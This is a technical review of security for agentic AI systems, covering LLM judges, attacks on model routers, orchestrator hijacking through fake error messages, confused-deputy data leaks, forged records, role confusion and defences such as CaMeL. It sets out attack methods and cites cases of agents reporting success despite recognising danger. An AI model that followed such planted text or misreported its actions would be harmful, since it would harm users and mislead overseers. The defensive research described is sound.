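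The benchmark also revealed four programming errors that design reviews had missed, including the two faults in approvals. A third error made the gate refuse every request of two kinds, which looked like strict enforcement. The fourth made the log lose records when several processes wrote at once, with 9.66% lost with two processes and 31.32% with eight. Testing the log with one agent at a time would not have revealed this loss. Making the processes take turns stopped it, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

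The study covers one computer and one operating system, and it tests a fixed set of commands instead of an attacker who learns from each refusal.

### A language model as the decision point

Google Cloud offers a policy engine that uses a language model as a judge to decide whether an agent's tool call is allowed. Pogorelec reported in November 2026 that it was available as a preview (*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, 2026). Administrators write rules in plain English, and the engine does not translate them into a formal language. According to Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview*, when an agent's model proposes a tool call, a gateway intercepts it and sends it to the judge along with the rules and the conversation. The judge checks whether the call matches what the user asked for and follows the rules. If either check fails, the gateway replaces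 the call with a message explaining the refusal.

In one of Google's examples, a rule forbids automatic refunds above $75. A customer asks for a refund on an $89 order, and the judge blocks the call. Cedar could enforce this rule exactly. Pogorelec describes a harder case, in which a finance team's agent may send unreleased quarterly results only to addresses within the company. Applying that rule requires recognising that an email contains unreleased results. In another case, a planning document contains a hidden instruction for the agent to delete a folder of drafts. The judge refuses because the user never asked for any deletions.

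The judge's log also differs from Cedar's because it includes a sentence explaining the verdict. In the sample entry in Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies*, a single refund check used 1,859 tokens. The explanation is easier to read than a set of field values, but a model wrote it too, and nobody can repeat the evaluation exactly to confirm that it gives the real reason for the verdict.

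A judge may also accept claims that a fixed rule would not. In an example from Google Cloud's *Best practices*, a rule requires a manager's approval before an agent starts a marketing campaign. The user writes that a vice president has approved the $50,000 budget, and the judge allows the campaign because the conversation now contains an approval, although nobody has checked with the vice president. With Cedar, the company would need to include an approval field in the request and decide who could fill it in. The company could connect the judge to the same record of approvals, but a rule in plain English doesn't force anyone to think about where the evidence comes from.

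### Repeated attempts against a judge

Even a low error rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 2% of forbidden calls and its errors are independent. It blocks one attempt with probability 0.98 and all of 50 attempts with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. The chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 0.64,

or 64%. It passes one half after 35 attempts. A fixed rule that correctly forbids the call blocks it all 50 times. But if the rule has a gap, the attack gets through every time.

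Real attempts are rarely independent. If the judge gives the same answer to the same text, repeating a failed attempt doesn't help the attacker, but an attacker who finds wording that works can reuse it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attackers got past both an agent's model and its guard by combining two texts, one written to defeat each. The company can reduce the danger by limiting attempts. If the gateway suspends an agent after its third refused call, the same 2% error rate gives the attacker about a 6% chance of success instead of 64%.

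The 2% is only an illustration. Error rates vary with the rule, and the nine judges that Pandey and colleagues tested blocked an openly forbidden transfer in every trial. Jing also had three models make the decisions, with instructions to require approval for anything dangerous. They judged 150 of the benchmark's cases five times each. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 56, and GPT-6 Astra all 59.

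These results may understate the models' performance, because Jing again counted a request for confirmation as permission. GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but it asked for confirmation in about a third of its decisions. The prompt also gave the models only a general instruction, whereas Google's judge gets specific rules and the user's request. The models' inconsistency is harder to attribute to the test's design. With randomness set to its minimum, the five answers to the same case agreed only 49% to 71% of the time, depending on the model. Pogorelec quotes a similar warning to customers from Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google: "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary."

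### Rules that only a judge can apply

The argument for judges is that some rules, such as "do not overshare", can't be stated exactly. Cedar can't enforce a rule against telling suppliers about salaries, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* says that formal policy languages in general can't express "do not share sensitive data". Without a judge, the company must either forbid the assistant to write to suppliers or accept whatever it writes.

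A judge can also compare an action with the user's request. A fixed rule can't forbid all deletions if users sometimes ask for them, and nobody can write a separate rule for every request in advance. In Pogorelec's example with the hidden text, the agent had permission to delete drafts, and the deletion was wrong only because nobody had asked for it.

Rules for a judge still need careful wording. In *Best practices*, Google Cloud warns against terms such as "too expensive" and "reasonable", and recommends exact limits and the tool's own field names. One of its example rules allows cloud servers only in two regions and for at most 72 hours. Cedar or Open Policy Agent could enforce such a rule without error, so it doesn't need a judge. A judge is more useful for rules that can't be written this exactly, but it is also least reliable on those rules.

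A company can use both kinds of check and require every call to pass each of them. The judge can then only add refusals to those made by the fixed rules, so a manipulated judge can't approve a payment to an unlisted account. Google Cloud recommends using its judge in addition to ordinary permissions, and the sidecar that Tran and colleagues propose also contains both kinds of check. However, each check adds its own false refusals. If the fixed rules wrongly block 5% of legitimate calls and the judge wrongly blocks another 5% of the rest, together they block almost 10%.

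### The gap between a rule's terms and an action's meaning

Another difficulty, besides vague wording, is the "semantic gap" that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes between the terms people use in a policy and the level at which software can enforce it. An ordinary computer enforces policies at several layers. The operating system controls which files a browser may open, while the browser controls which websites receive its cookies, because the operating system cannot identify cookies. An agent turns a broad request directly into commands, web requests and clicks, with no layers in between where such rules could apply.

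Jing's disguised commands exploit this gap even though "do not delete protected files" is a clear rule. The text rules matched certain commands and paths, but the same deletion can be written in many ways. The sandbox did better because it acts when a program tries to change a file, however the command is written. Its one real failure had a similar cause. It treated writing and deleting as different operations.

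For the invoice system, this is a reason to check payments at the bank connection rather than in the orchestrator's plan. By then, a payment has an account number and an amount, and the agent's wording no longer matters. But a check there can't establish whether the company received the paper. Enforcing policy closer to the final action makes the action harder to disguise, but leaves less information about the reason for it.

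### Turning plain-language wishes into rules

Companies usually write their policies in ordinary prose, and few of their staff can write Cedar or Rego. Many developers therefore want a language model to translate the policies. Unlike a model used as a judge, the translator runs only once, in advance, and people can inspect the result before it takes effect. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) warns, however, that a translator can leave out a condition, add an unsupported rule, or misrepresent the text, and that enforcement can't recover the missing intent. The paper recommends checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on the requirements.

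*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* states what a correct translation would need. The text and the rules must lead to the same decision in every situation the system can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the text is ambiguous, and any program that interprets it can make mistakes. The paper leaves three problems open:

- Someone has to define the terms that the text takes for granted, such as which websites count as trusted.
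- Researchers need restricted forms of text or rules for which the comparison becomes reliable.
- A translator should come with a limit on how far its rules can differ from the text, and should be able to update them as a task changes.

An example from Vatsa and colleagues shows how a wrong translation can look right. A musician shares an album and writes that band members may download any track. A model could give each user a role and let anyone with the role "band member" download the album, but members of every other band could then download it too. The rule is valid Cedar and reads like the original sentence. No later check can find the mistake, because the schema cannot record which band someone belongs to.

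Their system, AutoCedar, has a person or a model approve the meaning of the requirements before another model writes the policy. It breaks the requirements into small statements for the reviewer, such as "the user belongs to this album's band". It then uses the approved statements to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. The model drafts a policy, and a verifier checks it against these limits for every possible request. When the researchers removed the ban on downloading unreleased tracks from one policy, the verifier produced a counterexample in which the album's producer downloads a track under embargo. The model can use counterexamples to repair its draft, but it can't change the limits.

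Vatsa and colleagues tested this on 200 requirements for which they had reference policies. When GPT-6-Luna wrote the policies directly, 132 (66%) matched the reference. When the same model used AutoCedar, 178 (89%) did. AutoCedar returned 197 policies that passed all its checks, but 19 of them differed from the reference. The verifier confirmed that those 19 met their targets, but the targets did not match the intended rules.

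The difference was larger when the model also had to write the schema. The researchers took 316 requests from the requirements of a course registration system, a conference system and a medical records system. With direct generation, the schema could express 253 of them, and the policy decided only 109 of those correctly. Most of the errors were in the medical system, where the model's broad categories missed distinctions that the rules depended on. With AutoCedar, the schema could express 270, and the policy decided 268 of those correctly.

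*Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) reports much worse results for Rego. A model that wrote the rules directly got fewer than one in six of 372 requirements fully right, and in most of the failures it produced no policy. If the engine denies by default, a missing policy blocks legitimate work but lets nothing through. The mistakes in the policies it did write were more dangerous. Among 77 requirements that the model and the paper's own step-by-step system could both translate, the model included only two of five necessary checks on who owned a record, while the step-by-step system included all five. All the model's policies compiled, so the missing checks would not have caused an error message.

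Generated rules can also be too strict. Mondl and colleagues had a model translate an 88-rule policy for a medical records agent into Cedar, then replayed recorded runs of the agent through the resulting rules. Other researchers had earlier written rules by hand for only 23 of the 88. On tasks without an attack, the generated rules blocked 94% to 100% of the runs in which the agent tried to change a record. The rules that fired most often required the agent to restate the patient's details and get confirmation before each change.

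Mondl and colleagues present the high block rate as evidence that their rules cover more of the policy, but did not measure whether the agent could still do its job. A live agent might have responded to a refusal by asking for confirmation, which a recording can't do. But a system that stopped nearly every update to a patient's record would be of little use to a hospital. Mondl and colleagues acknowledge that when rules are too narrow, developers tend to turn the protection off entirely.

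## Routers and orchestrators that are themselves language models

Before a policy engine decides whether a payment may go ahead, the invoice system's router has already picked a model for the document, and its orchestrator has picked the agents and written their instructions. Both decide by reading text, some of it written by strangers. SDN controllers also react to packets from anyone, but they use only a few fixed header fields, whereas a router scores the whole query and an orchestrator reads whatever its agents report.

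### Control plane integrity

Shafran and colleagues define exactly what an attacker can break here. Their definition has three parts: a transcript, a policy and an adversary. The transcript lists every call to a model, in order:

*T* = (*i*₁, *z*₁), (*i*₂, *z*₂), …, (*i*ₘ, *z*ₘ)

Each *i* names a model, and each *z* is the text that model received. A router that chooses between a strong and a weak model makes one call per query, so its transcript for a query *x* is either (strong, *x*) or (weak, *x*). The policy is a predicate, a test that any series of transcripts either passes or fails. The adversary supplies inputs and succeeds if the resulting transcripts fail the test. A control plane has integrity if no adversary can succeed.

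Suppose an operator wants at most a share ε of queries to reach the expensive model. If *n* out of *q* queries go there, the policy holds when *n*/*q* ≤ ε. With 200 queries and ε = 0.5, the limit is 100 calls to that model. The router doesn't enforce this cap because it doesn't track how many queries it has sent there. It only compares each query's score with the threshold τ, which the operator has set so that about half of a sample of ordinary queries score above it. An attacker whose queries all score high breaks the cap without changing τ.

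Like the gateway that limits daily payments, a gateway could instead allow a fixed number of calls to the strong model each day and send the rest to the weak model. This would cap the bill regardless of what anyone typed, but an attacker could use up the allowance early and leave other customers with the weak model for the rest of the day.

The adversary may want to run up the operator's costs or to profit from arbitrage. If an application charges *X* dollars per query and the strong model costs *Y* > *X* when bought directly, a customer who forces every query to the strong model saves *Y* − *X* each time. This customer also needs good answers, so the changes that force the routing must not make the answers worse.

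The definition covers any policy about which model receives what, so it also fits orchestrators, whose transcripts are longer. For example, a policy might state that the agent that runs code receives no instruction that originated in a web page. However, Shafran and colleagues tested only the cap.

### The attack on four routers

In January 2025, Shafran and colleagues published tests of four open-source routers. One compares the query with past queries for which people had judged which answer was better. Another uses a learned scoring function (matrix factorisation), and a third is a classifier built on BERT, a small language model. The fourth is a version of Llama-3-8B trained to rate how hard a query is. The researchers set each router's threshold so that about half the queries would go to the strong model, then added the same short string of text to every query. This was a white-box attack,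 meaning the attacker knows how the router computes its scores.

The table gives the share of queries that went to the strong model before and after the attack, on open-ended questions (MT-Bench), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

| Benchmark | Similarity | Matrix factorisation | BERT | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 81% → 100% | 58% → 100% | 67% → 100% | 57% → 88% |
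| MMLU | 43% → 94% | 53% → 90% | 47% → 100% | 53% → 98% |
| GSM8K | 52% → 99% | 54% → 100% | 56% → 100% | 53% → 97% |

The strong model usually answered the question despite the added text. On the mathematics problems, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50% to 63–67%, because the added text led the routers to send nearly all the problems to the strong model.

This was not prompt injection. These routers compute a score and don't follow instructions, so an ordinary sentence asking for the query to count as complex had little effect when the researchers tried it. A prompted general-purpose language model used as a router does follow instructions, including the user's. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a user can tell it to ignore its rules and classify a message as easy.

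Strings that the researchers had developed on the open routers also worked on some commercial routers whose methods they didn't know. In late 2024, the strings raised the cost of a set of queries on the Unify router by a factor of about 1.7. On OpenRouter, some strings had no effect, while others moved every query to GPT-4o and raised the cost more than eightfold. The attack had less effect on NotDiamond, where 15% to 21% of the weak model's queries moved to the strong model, though NotDiamond already sent 82% of queries to the strong model. These products and models are now old. The 2026 survey *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* describes a later attack that also needs no access to the target router.

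### Filters in front of the router

A defence has to cost less than the strong model, or it cancels the savings from routing. Shafran and colleagues first tried a filter that measures how unnatural a text looks. On one router, it caught 97% of the altered queries and wrongly flagged 3% of the normal ones. They then made the added text look more natural, and the filter caught none at the same setting.

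Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RerouteGuard*, trained a small model to detect attacks on routers. It compares each new query with four normal ones and blocks the query if most of the comparisons suggest an attack. The known attacks moved 86% to 100% of simple queries to the strong model without a defence, and none with the filter. Each check took about nine milliseconds. Letting four routers vote didn't help, because the same strings fooled all four.

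The filter was less effective against attackers who took it into account. When Zhang and colleagues gave the attacker full access to the router and the filter, 26% to 32% of attempts succeeded. The filter also flags some of the queries that most need the strong model. Its accuracy was 96% when the researchers tested it on genuinely hard questions.

*Smart Model Routing* recommends basing the routing decision on the task type that the calling program declares, the customer's account tier, and a fixed list of cases that need special handling for safety, rather than on untrusted text. In the invoice system, whether the vendor is new is a better basis for routing than the number of pages, because the company has its own record of vendors, while the sender controls the page count. But such facts can't distinguish hard questions from easy ones, which is what the operator bought the router to do.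 One compromise is to use fixed facts to determine which models are acceptable, and the score to choose among them.

A router that learns from its own decisions can reinforce its mistakes over successive rounds of training. If it rarely sends a certain kind of query to the strong model, the next round has few examples of the strong model succeeding on such queries, so the router keeps sending them elsewhere. An attacker who can send many queries might create such a bias.

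### When misrouting costs money and when it costs safety

If all the models behind a router are equally safe and have the same permissions, misrouting wastes money or lowers the quality of answers. Misrouting affects safety when the models differ in what they refuse, how easily text can mislead them, or which tools they can use.

Zhang and colleagues measured the first of these differences with 250 harmful requests, most of them disguised to get past a model's safeguards. GPT-4o, the strong model, gave harmful answers to 10.4% of them, and Mixtral 8x7B, the weak one, to 76.0%. A router that sent half the requests to each gave harmful answers to 42.8%. After an attack pushed 96.2% of the requests to Mixtral, the figure was 73.4%. The mix of models explains both results almost exactly:

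0.500 × 76.0 + 0.500 × 10.4 ≈ 43.2

0.962 × 76.0 + 0.038 × 10.4 ≈ 73.5

The attack therefore added about 31 percentage points, but the router had already added about 32 compared with using GPT-4o alone. An operator who considers only attacks on the router would miss about half of the increase. A router that scores difficulty does not assess whether a prompt is harmful, and *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (2025) likewise found that most prompts from a standard set of harmful requests went to the weaker model.

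This was the most vulnerable of the four routers. On the other three, no attack raised the rate of harmful answers by more than 14 points, and some slightly lowered it. Steering queries to a weak model is harder than steering them to a strong one, probably because any added text tends to make a query look more complex.

Mass-market products also use routers. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, used a router to choose among several variants of the model in real time, and that many users had assumed they were talking to a single model. Zhang and colleagues cite a news report that people got harmful answers from GPT-5 by adding a request for a quick reply, which sent the query to a cheaper and less careful variant.

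In the invoice system, the router sends single-page documents to the cheap model, so a fraudster can reach that model by submitting a one-page invoice, without having to trick the router. If the cheap model is easier to deceive about the amount, the fraud becomes easier, because the gateway doesn't catch a false amount within the limit.

### Routing requests to the safest model

An operator could also use a router to improve safety, by sending each request to the model least likely to do harm with it. Bhatti and Vaddina (2026), in *False Floors*, compared such routers with a simpler policy of using one model, chosen on past data, for every request. On a set of safety tests with 44 models, they trained the router on some categories of harm and tested it on others, since a safety router is meant to handle requests unlike those it has already seen. The router's harm rate was 0.7 points lower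 than the single model's when it had two models to choose from, and 3.1 points lower when it had all 44. The median difference was zero, and in 82% to 91% of the comparisons the router picked the single model for every request.

A major routing benchmark compares routers with a single model chosen using the test results, which no operator has in advance. Bhatti and Vaddina found that this made no difference in the benchmark's own setting, but in their safety tests it made routers look worse than they were when requests came from new categories of harm. Even after they corrected for this, the benefit of routing was small.

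For agents, timing limits the benefit further. The router chooses a model from the user's request before the agent opens any web page or email, so it can't respond to an injection in that content. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of such attacks, even a perfect router would have reduced harm by at most two percentage points. The best models were already close to zero harm there, which left little to gain.

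### Status messages that steer an orchestrator

An orchestrator avoids this timing problem by choosing again after every step, based on what its agents report. Those reports include error messages and progress updates, which Triedman and colleagues distinguish from the content the agents produce. Their 2025 experiments show that an attacker can exploit these messages.

"Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code" tested three open-source frameworks, AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT, with then-current models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. In the main test, the user makes an ordinary request for the system to look at a web page. The page contains text that resembles an error message and says the content will open only if the system runs a certain file. The browsing agent reports this text as its result. The orchestrator treats it as an obstacle to the user's request and tells another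 agent to run the file, which gives the attacker remote access to the computer.

Averaged over the models, the malicious page succeeded in 45% to 64% of trials, depending on the framework and the type of orchestrator. Individual combinations ranged from 2% to 100%. When the user directly asked for malicious code to be run, GPT-4o never complied and GPT-4o mini complied 6% of the time, but both ran the code in 43% to 100% of trials in the web page test. Ordinary prompt injections, which told an agent to do something harmful, almost never worked.

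Robust agents didn't protect the system, because each one handled a step that looked reasonable. The browsing agent reported an error, the orchestrator tried to get past it, and the last agent followed an instruction from its own orchestrator. A refusal by one agent didn't stop the others. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code, so the file agent wrote some and added a comment warning against running it. A third agent then ran it. In several other runs, the coding agent recognised the danger but reported success to the orchestrator, which then ordered it to go ahead.

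Running AutoGen's agents in a fixed order, instead of having a model choose the next one, didn't solve the problem either. The attack still succeeded in 58% of trials. The agents share a history of what the others did and reported, so a false error message can change what an agent does on its turn.

These models are two generations old, but the weakness persists. In 2026, Mallick and colleagues tested Magentic-One, one of the AutoGen orchestrators in these experiments, with two GPT-5.6 models, and it blocked fewer than half of the replanning attacks with each.

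### The confused deputy

Triedman and colleagues classify their attack as a case of the confused deputy, a problem that Norm Hardy described in 1988. A deputy is a program that acts for others and has permissions that they lack. Hardy's example was a compiler that had permission to write to the system directory where it kept usage statistics. That directory also held the billing records. A user without access to those records named the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrote it. The system allowed this because it checked only whether the compiler had permission to write there, not on whose behalf it was writing.

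The same thing happens with the $900 release fee in the invoice system. The reader can't make payments, but the orchestrator can order them, so the stranger's request reaches the gateway under the payment agent's login. The policy engine checks whether the payment agent may pay, just as the operating system checked the compiler's permissions. No field in the request records that a stranger suggested the payment, so only the vendor list stops it.

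A general remedy has to track where a request came from or keep such text away from the component that plans. Instructing the orchestrator to be more careful is a weaker remedy, because it often can't identify the source of a sentence after another agent has rewritten it.

### One planted text and three agents

In *OMNI-LEAK*, Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026) built a confused deputy out of three agents. An orchestrator directs one agent that queries a company's database and another that sends emails. The database has a public table and a private one with employees' Social Security numbers. Attackers can't reach the private table through the system, because the database agent can't read or even detect it for users without the right privilege.

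The attacker instead plants text in the public table, for example in the field for a department's name. Later, a user with access to the private numbers asks an innocent question, such as which department Mark works in. The database agent reads the planted text, fetches the numbers and tells the orchestrator that they must be sent to a certain address. The orchestrator passes this to the email agent, which sends them. The access control worked as designed, since the user was allowed to read all of this data, but it didn't restrict where the data could go afterwards. A fixed rule against emailing outside addresses would have blocked this message.

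Naik and colleagues ran the attack 3,000 times on each of five models. GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once every 4 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once every 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once every 17 to 56, depending on the size of the database and whether the attacker knew its layout. The reasoning model o4-mini leaked them only on the smallest database, once in 500 queries, and Claude Sonnet 4 never did. Every test question touched the planted text, so leaks would be less frequent in a real company, but the attacker can leave the text in place and wait for a question that touches it.

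The researchers then combined the most robust model with the most vulnerable one. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the orchestrator and GPT-4.1 mini in the other two roles, the attack succeeded about once in every 6 to 16 queries. With the roles reversed, it usually failed entirely and otherwise needed at least 84 queries. In the first setup, GPT-4.1 mini paraphrased the planted instruction before it reached Claude, and the paraphrase no longer looked suspicious, so Claude's good judgment was of little use.

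*Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) gives comparable figures for a system of six agents. Injections from one agent to another succeeded 31% of the time, and attacks that spread through the orchestrator succeeded 28% of the time. Attacks through the orchestrator did the most damage per success because they let the compromise of one agent spread to the whole system.

### Strong orchestrators with weaker readers

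All five models in the OMNI-LEAK tests date from 2025. Wang and Mannby (2026), in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, tested newer models in two widely used coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They asked a question about a fictional archive where they had planted forged records alongside the genuine one. A careful reader could detect the forgeries because each was dated before the record it claimed to correct and lacked the reference line that every genuine record had.

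One forgery was a note, signed with a senior archivist's title, claiming that the record had been misread. Claude Opus 5 accepted this note in 1 of 180 trials when it searched the files itself, but gave the wrong answer in 20 of 180 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 searched for it. With a set of five forged documents, delegating the search to Haiku raised the number of wrong answers from 1 to 75. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol gave no wrong answers in response to the signed note when it read the files alone, but the system gave 44 when GPT-5.6 Terra read them. When the sub-agent was as strong as the orchestrator, the same attacks succeeded at most once in 180 trials. Delegating a search of clean files caused no errors, so delegation alone does not explain the failures.

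Wang and Mannby found that false records that looked real and contained no instructions often succeeded, whereas explicit instructions to the model failed wherever they tried them. The successful forgeries violate premise 4 of the guarantee (the facts are true), and training a model to ignore injected instructions doesn't address this.

The paper's title is too strong, however. Strong models accepted some forgeries even when they read the files themselves. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted a forged correction notice in 172 of 180 trials, and Claude Opus 5 accepted it in 175 without the two clues. Using a weak reader makes a difference for forgeries that a strong model would have caught. The researchers also forced the orchestrators to delegate, by removing Claude's file tools and by instructing Codex to do so, so the results don't show how often these products fail when they can choose whether to delegate.

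In a separate simulation, a final model received only a report from another agent that had been misled. Five strong models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, gave the wrong answer in 95% to 98% of trials. When they also received the original source, none of the five made an error in 780 trials, although the reports were as wrong as before. In Claude Code, simply telling the orchestrator that the files might be unreliable reduced errors from 15 in 40 trials to 1 in 40.

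For the invoice system, this suggests giving the orchestrator the invoice along with the reader's summary when the amount is large. The orchestrator can then check the summary, but it also reads the stranger's text directly, which exposes it to the injections that a separate reader was supposed to keep away from it.

### Trust in an agent's label

An orchestrator also has to decide which agent to believe when two disagree. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's label can sway this decision. In its benchmark, an orchestrator works with four sub-agents, one of which has a risky goal. The researchers could change a sub-agent's label, such as the name of its model or the company behind it, without changing the model. In one run, the user wanted to free disk space, and an installed cleaning tool was set to delete every cache directory. The orchestrator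 let a sub-agent labelled as a member of the orchestrator's own model family run the tool. Another sub-agent checked the tool only after the deletion.

When one sub-agent gave a risky response and another contradicted it, the orchestrator acted on the risky response in 72.0% of cases on average across 16 combinations of orchestrator and software, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. Such contradictions were uncommon. There were 760 of these failures in the benchmark's 27,826 runs, and the systems that failed this way most often tended to end with the least harm. The orchestrators' limited use of good advice is more worrying. When they had to consult all four sub-agents, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in only 25.0%.

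Swapping the family labels nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky response. Mao and colleagues tried three defences, and hiding the labels helped most consistently. Checking before acting helped only when the surrounding software passed enough of the sub-agents' evidence to the orchestrator. A company could also have a trusted service sign each label, so that no agent could pose as another. But a signature proves only which model produced a response, and the orchestrators sometimes followed the risky sub-agent even under its true label.

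## Keeping untrusted text away from planning

If an orchestrator plans from its agents' reports, anyone whose text ends up in those reports can influence the plan. Telephone engineers had a similar problem in the 1960s. The American network used in-band signalling, which Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), describes as mixing control signals into the payload, the content that a network carries. As Schneier recounts, a caller who played a 2,600-hertz tone into a pay phone could make free calls, and John Draper found that a toy whistle from a cereal box produced that tone. Other callers imitated the tones that signalled coins dropping into the phone. AT&T could change the tones, complicate them or keep them secret, but callers could still imitate commands as long as commands and voices shared a line. Signaling System 7, which became the standard in the 1980s, moved the commands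 to a separate channel, so tones played into the phone no longer controlled the network.

Schneier argued in 2024 that language models mix commands with data, as early telephone networks did, and that nobody can repair them in the same way, by separating the two. A telephone exchange doesn't need the content of a call, but a model is useful because the text it reads changes what it does. He expected only piecemeal defences, though he thought a researcher might one day find a way to separate commands from data. Databases already do this with prepared statements, which send a command separately from a user's data so that the database never interprets the data as a command. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that models have no equivalent, and conjectures that persistent attackers will always get past defences that rely on the model to separate instructions from data.

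### Why ranking instructions does not create a second channel

Developers mark each part of a model's input with tags that give its source, such as the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. They then train the model to give some sources more authority than others, a ranking known as an instruction hierarchy. For example, the model should use the information in an invoice but never follow instructions written in it. However, the tags are tokens in the same stream as the text they mark, and only training makes the model follow the ranking.

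Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined how well this works inside models. They trained simple classifiers to estimate, from a model's internal state, which source the model attributes each token to. The training texts differed only in their tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then tested the classifiers on a conversation about gardening. The classifiers gave passages in the style of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct tags, and 83% with no tags. The probability was still 85% when the tags marked the whole conversation as the user's words, so in this model, writing in the style of reasoning had the same effect as tagging the text as reasoning.

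Attackers can exploit this because they control the style of their text, though not the tags. Ye and colleagues had agents summarise a web page that contained a hidden command to upload a file of secrets. The command alone succeeded in at most 2% of trials with most models. When the researchers added forged reasoning in the model's style, it succeeded in 56% to 70%. In a related test, rewording the forgeries to remove the style but keep the argument reduced their success rate from 61% to 10%.

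Those models date from 2025, and newer ones resist attacks better. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) describes a public competition in which people made 272,000 attempts against 13 models, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) reports that by autumn 2026, attacks from that competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

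Kurakin and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, then tried a stronger attacker. To measure whether models follow the ranking rather than whether they recognise danger, they aimed each attack at a harmless but irrelevant tool call, such as recording someone's blood pressure during a task about booking a tutor. Sixteen cooperating agents had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model, held out in 87 scenarios for 150 attempts and in 66 for all 320. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each held out in one.

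The tests left out Google's defences outside the model, and the attacker saw how the target responded to each attempt. A stranger who emails invoices would rarely get such feedback, but could practise on the same model elsewhere. Training has made attacks much harder, and weaker attacking models rarely beat Gemini 4 Argon within 150 attempts. But this protection depends on the attacker's skill, whereas Signaling System 7 stopped whistlers regardless of skill.

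### Two models and a controller

Instead of training a model to ignore commands in an invoice, a builder can keep the invoice away from the model that plans. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models. A privileged model has the tools and takes requests from the user. A quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. A controller, which is ordinary software, passes material between them. In the invoice system, a payment would go like this:

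1. A clerk asks the system to pay the latest invoice, and the controller passes the request to the privileged model.
2. The privileged model asks for the invoice. The controller fetches it, stores it under the name `$INVOICE`, and tells the privileged model only the name.
3. The privileged model asks for the amount and account number in `$INVOICE`. The controller gives the text to the quarantined model, which extracts them.
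4. The controller stores the answers as `$AMOUNT` and `$ACCOUNT`, again showing the privileged model only the names.
5. The privileged model orders a payment of `$AMOUNT` to `$ACCOUNT`. The controller fills in the values and sends the call to the gateway.

If the invoice demands a $900 release fee, the privileged model never reads the demand. Willison lets the controller reveal an answer to that model only after checking that it belongs to a fixed set of categories. Kaer's list of permitted reasons for failure works on the same principle.

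As long as the controller keeps untrusted text away from the privileged model, whoever wrote that text can't change which steps the model requests. Willison published the idea without a benchmark and called it "pretty bad" because it makes assistants more complicated and less pleasant to use. The protection fails if even one later feature passes raw text to the privileged model, or if someone tricks a user into pasting in hostile text.

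The pattern protects the plan but not the values in it. The quarantined model reads the stranger's text, so it may return the stranger's account number as `$ACCOUNT`. The privileged model then requests the right steps, but the money goes to the stranger's account. The vendor list would stop that payment, but an assistant that has to send a document to an address in meeting notes may have no such list.

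### CaMeL: a program written before reading

Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out this weakness in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) and proposed a system called CaMeL to fix it. As Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains, the privileged model sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program in a restricted form of Python. For an invoice, the program might be:

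```
invoice = get_latest_invoice()
bill = ask_quarantined_model("Find the amount and account", invoice)
pay(account=bill.account, amount=bill.amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and tags each value with its source and who may read it. These tags are called capabilities. The invoice is untrusted, so everything in `bill` is untrusted too. Before the last line runs, the interpreter checks a policy, such as one that allows payments only to accounts from a trusted source. `bill.account` fails this check, so the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the user. When the orchestrator ordered the release fee, the request sent to the policy engine didn't show that a stranger had provided the account. Capabilities supply that information.

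This design guarantees that untrusted text cannot add a step to the program and that every call passes the policy. The text can still affect which branch runs if the program contains a condition. The quarantined model can be small and run on the user's own computer, so the provider of the privileged model never sees the invoices. But someone has to write and maintain the policies, and users who get too many approval requests may start to accept them all.

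The usual test for these designs is AgentDojo, which has 97 tasks in office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminates nearly all the benchmark's attacks with comparable task performance. Later tests by other researchers confirm the result on attacks but not on task performance. In the experiments for *Trident*, no attack on CaMeL succeeded, but with GPT-4.1 it completed 42.3% of the tasks when there was no attack, against 82.5% for an unprotected agent. CaMeL also cost more, at $0.034 per run instead of $0.012. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a competing system, found that CaMeL completed 37.5% of the banking tasks with its policies switched on, about half as many as without them.

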